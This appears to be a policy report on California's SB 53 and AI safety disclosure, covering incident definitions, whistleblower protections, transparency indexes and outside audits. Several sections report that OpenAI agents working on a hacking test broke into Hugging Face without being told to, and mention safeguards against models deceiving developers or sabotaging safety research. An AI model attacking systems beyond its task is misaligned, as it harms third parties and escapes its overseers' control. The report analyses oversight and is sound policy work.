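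Companies may also have legal reasons to say as little as possible. A candid report shows what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI published an unusually frank account in August, and the state had sued it by November. The account may not have caused the lawsuit, since Bonta had already begun to investigate, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that one followed the other.

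GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. If the protection covered only the report, a state could still sue over the conduct using other evidence, but if it also covered the conduct, a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting promptly.

### No change to the law so far

California has not yet amended its definition of a critical safety incident. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which ordered a state agency to recommend changes to the AI safety laws by 16 November. One question for the agency is whether the definition should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

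Recommendations released on 18 November call for expanded incident reporting and much heavier duties, such as mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

The simplest amendment would remove the requirement of death or injury from the existing category for loss of control. The category would then probably cover the Hugging Face breach. But Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define. A company could argue that an agent was never out of control if it was pursuing its assigned task and stopped when engineers switched it off.

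New York and Illinois adopted California's definition word for word, so both states will have the same gap when their laws take effect in January 2027. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same small set of events. New York can probably respond fastest, since its new AI office does not have to wait for a new statute.

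## Can employees safely report what companies leave out?

Outsiders can check only what a company publishes. Suppose a company runs six tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its transparency report summarises only the five that went well. Scientists can criticise those five tests, but they will not learn of the sixth unless someone who knows about it tells them.

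Disclosure laws therefore depend on employees who know what happened and can bear the consequences of reporting it. At AI companies, they may risk losing equity as well as their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

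### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The main protections in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are for a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk ...". It is unclear how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, suggests that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the specialists in catastrophic risk.

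A covered employee may report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so the act also protects employees who are reasonably mistaken. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act does not list journalists, and LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a federal authority.

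The act's definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold for reporting a danger. LawAI points out that the wording appears to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

Developers may not retaliate against covered employees for these reports or use contracts to prevent such reports. Suppose an evaluator tells the Attorney General about a hidden test and the company fires her three weeks later. In court, she must show that her report probably contributed to her firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary court order before the trial, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in effect during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

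An employee's own lawsuit is likely to worry the company more than any fine. LawAI puts the state penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, and the act's $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act does not specify back pay or damages and still allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

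Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. But if only four people ran a test, a manager can probably guess which of them complained, and LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly bar companies from trying to find out. Employees can use the channel on a good-faith suspicion, but the ban on retaliation protects only those who had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports a hunch could therefore follow the rules and still have no claim under the act if the company identifies and punishes them.

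### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to employees in safety roles, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) in the San Francisco Public Press. The change excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff.

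The newspaper could not find out who had asked for the changes. Senator Scott Wiener said he could not recall the details. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and campaigners but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly, and that companies were legitimately concerned about their trade secrets. This argument would be strong against protecting leaks to the press but is weaker against protecting contractors who report to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records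 requests and could have done the same for contractors' reports.

Wiener defended SB 53 by saying that it protects people who report dangerous practices even if those practices are legal, a protection he believed was new. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had done this for years and also protect contractors.

The act protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger before it causes any harm. It also protects them if they report a breach of the act, such as a skipped safety test, whether or not the breach endangers anyone. The investigation therefore overstates its criticism that, outside the most catastrophic cases, employees have protection only after somebody has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the act uses them to define whose job qualifies for protection, not what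 that person may report.

Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy raised a better objection, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk might cause. The "reasonable cause" standard helps, but a cautious employee may still not want to risk their career on an estimate of how many people could die.

### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose three people work on the same model for a large frontier developer in California. One is an employee who tests models for biological risk. Another is a software engineer on the billing system who saw the test results in a shared folder. The third is a self-employed biologist the company hired for two months to try to get past the model's filters.

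The company might alarm all three by omitting a bad result from its transparency report, which violates SB 53 if its framework required the test. Or it might alarm them by running the model internally with protections that they all consider dangerously weak but that its framework allows.

| Who reports it | The hidden result | The weak but lawful protections |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 if the danger is catastrophic |
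| Engineer | Protected by general California law | Probably no protection in these statutes |
| Contractor | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |

The engineer has to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) explains that this section protects employees in every industry who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company. SB 53 helps the engineer indirectly by making many safety failures illegal. But section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law. The engineer could still sue under the common law, since California courts allow claims by employees whose firing goes against public policy. Luskin thinks this gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's heavy burdens.

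The contractor would first have to persuade a court that she was really an employee. LawAI thinks this argument could work for people on long, full-time contracts with one company, but a two-month job doesn't fit that description. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, is less dismissive and warns developers that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold more than one company liable as an employer. Staff at independent testing organisations are in a similar position because the developer doesn't employ them.

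### Other jurisdictions

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clauses, but New York workers may have better protection than Californians. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors more broadly than California's does, and it covers dangers to public health or safety even if they threaten only one person. Illinois's SB 315 follows California's approach.

A proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect the contractor in the example. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

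The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, including to Congress. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. It could not use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep the case out of court.

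Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps. The only legal violations it covers are those of federal law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if the breach also created a serious danger. Even then, the whistleblower would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The bill also leaves out employees of outside organisations that test a developer's models.

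Article 87 of the EU's AI Act protects whistleblowers starting in August 2026, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, and the AI Office launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. LawAI notes that the EU's general whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members. This matters in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and a company could punish one for what the other reported.

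### How often do employees speak up?

California has published no figures on employees' reports under SB 53. The Attorney General's first yearly count is due from January 2027, and it will not include complaints made only within a company.

Companies have disclosed little about their whistleblowing policies. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and it had not committed to publishing statistics on how staff used it. OpenAI and Anthropic both updated their policies in 2026. The Information reports that when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one of the companies sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

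Surveys are not much help yet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in one survey had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). But the survey, by Movchan Agency, covered AI workers in general and counted concerns about accuracy as well as safety. AIWI has invited staff at six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey and has promised a report.

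Individual cases from 2026 are easier to find, though companies and employees dispute the facts. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. SB 53 would probably not have helped her unless she had reported a violation of law, because harm to children from a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

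Around 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and one says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers. Even if the researchers had warned evaluators of a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not clearly have protected them, because private evaluators are not among the law's permitted recipients of reports.

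Other employees have spoken out by leaving. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 and warned of risks. Employees who resign can no longer be fired, but they lose access to the evidence.

In April AIWI published six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and large technology companies. According to AIWI, people in most of these accounts raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside the company only after that failed. The accounts were selected, so they cannot show how often internal channels work.

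In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that programmes work better if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. SB 53 offers no payment, protects only some of the people who might report, and guarantees anonymity only to those who use the internal channel.

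### What officials can do with a report

An employee's report may be only one person's account, which the company can deny. An agency that can demand documents and question managers can find out who is right. LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. Officials are therefore least able to respond to reports of dangers that break no law, which SB 53 newly protects. The Attorney General could pass the evaluator's warning about weak protections to the governor or the legislature, but might be unable to do much else.

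He has more options if he can find another law to use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Among other things, it alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

An OpenAI employee who told the Attorney General about those signs in June could have given him several weeks' warning. General California law would probably have protected any employee who reasonably believed that the agents' conduct was illegal. But someone in the Attorney General's office would have had to see why the report mattered and act quickly. LawAI recommends giving both the Attorney General and Cal OES access to specialists for this purpose.

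A report can have some effect even if no official investigates it. Once directors have received an internal warning in a quarterly summary, they can't easily claim that nobody told them, which could help anyone who later sues the company over an injury.

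## Who can act on what companies disclose?

Under SB 53, a company makes most of its public disclosures by posting documents on its own website, and the act does not require anyone to read them. Posting a safety framework reduces danger only if what it says is true and relevant, somebody reads and understands it, and that person can do something the company cares about, such as suing it or taking business elsewhere. The company then has to respond by becoming safer rather than just looking safer.

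This chain works only if all four steps work. If each step works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 24% of the time.

### Two theories of mandatory disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave the best-known account of this chain in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They call laws that make organisations publish particular facts in order to change particular behaviour "targeted transparency". They argue that such a law works best if people receive the facts when they are about to make a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide. The organisation must then notice the change in people's choices and have a reason to improve. Fung and his co-authors analysed 18 of these policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that they found disclosures often failed or backfired because the information was poor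 or companies found loopholes.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, arguing in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosure mostly fails because ordinary people would have to absorb far more information than they want or can use. An American taking out a home loan can face 50 disclosure forms, and adding a clearer one would not help much. They also think legislators choose disclosure too readily because it costs the state little and offends few people.

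Their argument is strongest for documents that consumers are supposed to read. Hardly any chatbot users will study a safety framework, but SB 53 can still work if specialists do. However, a specialist who finds a problem has less direct influence than a customer, because a customer can stop paying while a specialist has to persuade someone else to act.

### Pollution figures and restaurant grades

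In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that required industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released every year, but the law did not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

*Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that investors reacted on the day the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out in 1989, when companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value. Reported releases of the original chemicals then fell by nearly half in about a decade.

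It is hard to know how much of that fall disclosure caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and nobody has comparable figures from before the reporting began. Plants also estimate their own releases. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors in 2006, they found that large reported drops did not always match the measurements.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and reported that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. For years, restaurant grading was a standard example of disclosure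 that works.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in 2019 with more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The 20% fall is therefore not good evidence that the grades prevented illness.

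The restaurant case should worry supporters of AI disclosure, because most of the steps between disclosure and public benefit seemed to work. Customers saw the grades and could eat elsewhere, and restaurants got better scores, yet the apparent health benefit disappeared on closer inspection. A benefit from AI disclosure will be even harder to measure. Ho and his co-authors could count hospital admissions, but AI catastrophes should be too rare for researchers to compare their numbers before and after a law.

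| | Toxic releases | Restaurant grades | AI safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the information | The plant | A county inspector | The developer |
| Can readers compare companies? | Yes, in pounds of each chemical | Yes, by letter | Only roughly; each company chooses its tests and wording |
| When readers see it | Once a year | At the door | When they look for it online |
| Can a reader avoid the danger by going elsewhere? | Only by moving house | Yes | Not if the danger is a catastrophe |

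AI disclosure is more like pollution disclosure than restaurant disclosure, because the people at risk may never have dealt with the company. To the extent that publishing pollution figures worked, it did so through journalists, investors and neighbours, and AI disclosures have similar readers. But disclosures under SB 53 are in prose, with no equivalent to the figure that was published for each plant.

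### Three gaps in training-data disclosure

Ho also co-wrote the January 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues. It is about laws that make developers describe their training data, chiefly California's AB 2013 and part of the EU's AI Act.

Their first complaint, which they call the specification gap, is that these laws require too little disclosure to meet the laws' own goals. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book needs to be able to look it up in the dataset, because a statement that the data included copyrighted works doesn't show whether hers was among them.

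The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues take their evidence from nutrition labels, which advocates often cite as a model for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

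Finally, companies may obey a disclosure law without changing as lawmakers hoped. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for listing too many allergens than too few. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources that nobody can interpret.

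These arguments don't all apply equally to safety disclosures. SB 53 names an enforcer and allows fines 400 times as large. Safety claims are also somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can test how a released model behaves but can rarely work out from the model what data it was trained on. The specification gap may be wider, though, because SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, while the public gets each company's summary of its own tests.

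Shen and colleagues recommend a common format for disclosures. They also want lawmakers to write disclosure rules with journalists, academics and nonprofits in mind as readers, because these groups can explain the documents to everyone else.

### Researchers who turn documents into scores

Transparency indexes give readers scores for comparing companies, which the law itself does not provide. The older of the two main indexes has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In December 2025 it covered 13 companies, which averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's average (Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*). xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes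 that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, since the industry has little incentive to be open.

Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports for scoring. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*). They also made several indicators stricter in 2025, which may explain some of the fall in scores. The scores predate SB 53 and cover models that companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

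This index has had a clear effect on policy. Governor Newsom's working group cited the index's 2024 scores as evidence that developers were disclosing too little, and SB 53 followed the group's recommendations. Rishi Bommasani's work on both the index and the group's report presumably helped. Few people have this expertise, and companies want to hire them too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google after the team finalised the scores, and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

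The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practices as well as openness. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Scores follow the American system, in which an F is 0 and a C is 2. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last, although it has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

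The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot fully reconstruct the results. Some indicators measure a company's politics as much as its safety, such as whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

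A bigger limitation is that the Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true. A company can therefore improve its grade by writing a better report, without changing its model.

The index has led companies to disclose some information that the law does not require. The institute sent all nine companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment, and published the answers from the five that replied. xAI had answered for every earlier edition but did not reply this time, and the institute could only report that.

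### A watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with that rating, against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

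OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

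Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

Disclosure and outside review worked well here. OpenAI had published a rule and a safety report, and a small group with no special access compared them within days. The complaint then went to the Attorney General's office, which would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No penalty or public ruling followed, so nobody outside the company and that office knows whether the complaint was wrong, unproven or unread. Other developers also learned nothing about how clear a framework has to be.

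### Did the Hugging Face agents cross OpenAI's own line?

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders faced the more serious question of whether a model had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in the same framework. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches "Critical", it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

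OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a definition of the Critical level for cybersecurity that a model can meet in either of two ways. The table compares each part of that definition with what the public knew about the breach by late July.

| Part of the definition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| **Finding flaws:** working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The agents exploited at least one unknown flaw, of unclear severity |
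| in many hardened, critical real-world systems | They broke through the defences of two companies |
| without human intervention | Nobody directed the attack |
| **Or planning attacks:** a novel strategy, devised and carried out from start to finish | They planned and completed an attack; its novelty is debatable |
| against hardened targets | Debatable |
| given only a high-level goal | They were trying to pass a hacking test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face |

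The case is stronger under the second definition than under the first, which requires "many" systems. Most specialists who made the comparison thought the agents had crossed the threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...* (2026), also by Nolan, Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this. He added that the phrase about severity levels was open to dispute, because the threshold might require flaws that give an attacker deeper control of a computer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

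OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the breach, as High. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical in *Path to Astra*. The unreleased model that took part in the attack had therefore not received that rating, and OpenAI did not explain why in these announcements.

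Johnston also returned to the February complaint. OpenAI had justified not using the extra safeguards by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now. He could ask this only because OpenAI had put its earlier reasoning in writing.

OpenAI did give up training time and computing power over Astra. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It attributed the slowdown to the breach and the tests of Astra, and did not mention outside critics.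 Pressure from critics may have helped, but the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the breach and the test results alarmed the company.

OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A clearer threshold would be good, but a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it can also raise it. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to see whether the threshold has changed.

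It is unclear which law, if any, made the old threshold binding. In February Nolan reported that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California, while the July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. SB 53 binds a company to its "frontier AI framework", so the answer depends on which document OpenAI uses to meet that duty, and a watchdog should be able to tell which one that is.

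### Journalists, customers and investors

Journalists can put a specialist's complaint to a company and report that it did not answer. A week after the breach became public, AI executives were among those calling on OpenAI to release more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). About a month later, OpenAI published its technical report, which included the embarrassing warnings from May and June. It might have done so anyway, but press attention made it harder to stay silent.

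Journalists also spread the index makers' work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the AI Safety Index to report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. As far as is publicly known, none of the four restored its promise as a result. After the breach, KQED cited the same finding to its general audience in California. Voters can learn from such stories that a company has dropped a promise, but the coverage lasts only a few days, less time than the company's new policy.

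Customers should have more influence, because companies depend on their money. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* told business readers that the grades raise a question about the suppliers they rely on, but warned that a grade does not certify how safely a particular model performs. But there is no well-documented case of a large customer leaving a developer over its grade or its framework.

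One reason may be that customers have no better supplier to choose. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure creates market pressure only if buyers have a real alternative. A business that thinks a C+ is too low for its AI supplier cannot switch to one with a B, because none of the nine companies got a B. Customers also bear only a small part of a catastrophic risk, so they may prefer a cheaper or more capable model to a safer one.

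Nobody seems to have repeated Hamilton's investor study with AI safety documents, and it would be hard to do. The companies he studied published comparable figures on a single day, whereas AI developers publish reports alongside new models, and news about a model's abilities probably moves share prices far more than the summary of its risks. Investors might pay more attention to a lawsuit, because it can cost the company money.

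### Legislators

A legislature can force every company to change at once, even the ones that ignore critics. The clearest example of legislatures using disclosure followed the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, the month the breach became public, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. In California, the Assembly held a hearing in August, the governor issued an order in September, and recommendations for stronger rules followed in November.

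Both responses began with facts that SB 53 had not required anyone to publish. The mandatory documents mattered later, because they let legislators see what OpenAI had promised and how little the law required.

Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that even OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, joined the calls to strengthen it. But legislatures act slowly and are more likely to respond to a dramatic event than to a worrying paragraph in a transparency report.

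### Consumer protection agencies

American law already forbids companies to deceive the public about what they sell, so published safety claims have legal force even without SB 53. If a developer falsely says that it monitors all its agents, a consumer protection agency can treat the claim as a deceptive practice, as it might treat a false claim about a medicine.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is investigating AI companies on this basis. The inquiry became public on 30 September 2026, when incidents that companies had not disclosed were drawing attention (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, the agency formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

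Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* relays a source's claim that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With both, its lawyers can compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew. The agency also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

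OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Axios reported in late October that Anthropic has said the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. The FTC, which has the power to demand internal records, has started asking for them but has not announced any findings.

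State attorneys general have similar powers. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything connected with the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*). California went furthest, suing OpenAI in November. The lawsuit accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The alleged deception concerned OpenAI's safety claims (ABC 10 News San Diego, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*).

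A ban on deception alone gives companies a reason to publish less, since they can avoid making false safety claims by making none. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to write documents that can later be used as evidence in a deception case. This may be one of the act's more useful effects, although it works best against specific claims.

The Attorney General has also obtained safety promises without relying on anything OpenAI published. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure, and his office was responsible for protecting its charitable assets. After an investigation of about a year and a half, he announced concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He could bargain because the company needed something from him, an advantage that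 readers of a transparency report rarely have.

### What outside readers still lack

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that SB 53 gives only whistleblowers a private right to sue, so other members of the public cannot use the act to sue a developer for breaking its framework. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of this in February, therefore could not sue the company under the act.

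Under a general right to sue, lawyers could bring weak cases over ambiguous sentences, and companies would respond by making their frameworks even vaguer. Shen and colleagues show that private lawsuits over food labels, which are much simpler, have been expensive and have not made claims much more reliable overall. They also describe a narrower option, which is to let competitors sue. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that it said misled people about its pomegranate content. An AI developer that pays for careful testing has a similar interest in exposing a rival that only pretends to test.

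A duty to reply to complaints would be cheaper than a right to sue. California could let qualified groups file a reasoned complaint and require the Attorney General to say within a set period, such as 90 days, whether he will act. He could still keep the details of an investigation secret. The EU's AI Act has a limited version of this, which lets businesses that build on a general-purpose model lodge complaints with the AI Office.

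Money is another constraint, because SB 53 does not pay anyone outside the government to read what companies publish. Much of the work depends on very few people. The Future of Life Institute lists two trackers of company safety practices, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, as important related efforts. Zach Stein-Perlman ran both, and neither had been updated since September 2025, about three months before the first compulsory frameworks were due.

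California's own capacity to act on disclosures is small but growing. In February Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). The developers he supervises can pay specialists far more than the state can.

Even with better funding, outsiders would have limited access. They can query a released model through its filters, but they usually cannot examine the version without filters, repeat the company's tests or read logs of what an agent did. In February OpenAI said that its tests and expert judgement showed no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could argue that this was implausible, but it could not rerun the tests.

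## Can outside auditors verify what companies say?

An outside auditor with enough access might be able to rerun the tests that the Midas Project could only argue about. The auditor could check whether a company followed its safety framework, whether its factual claims are true, or whether the framework is good enough to protect the public. An auditor who can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

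Suppose a company's framework lets it release a model only if its filters miss fewer than 1% of attempts to get dangerous biological advice, and its transparency report gives the rate as 0.4%. To check compliance, an auditor has to find out whether the company ran the test before release and whether managers acted on the result. She needs test logs, internal messages and interviews, but hardly any access to the model.

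To check the 0.4% figure, the auditor has to attack the filters herself. If she makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, she can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. She would need about 750 failed attempts in a row to be equally confident that it is below 0.4%. The result is useful only if her attempts resemble those of real attackers.

She can't learn from either check whether 1% is an acceptable limit. If people make a million attempts a year, that limit would allow up to 10,000 successes. She can estimate how dangerous the answers would be, but she needs a standard from outside the company to say that the limit is too lax. SB 53 leaves companies to set their own standards.

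### How much access does an auditor need?

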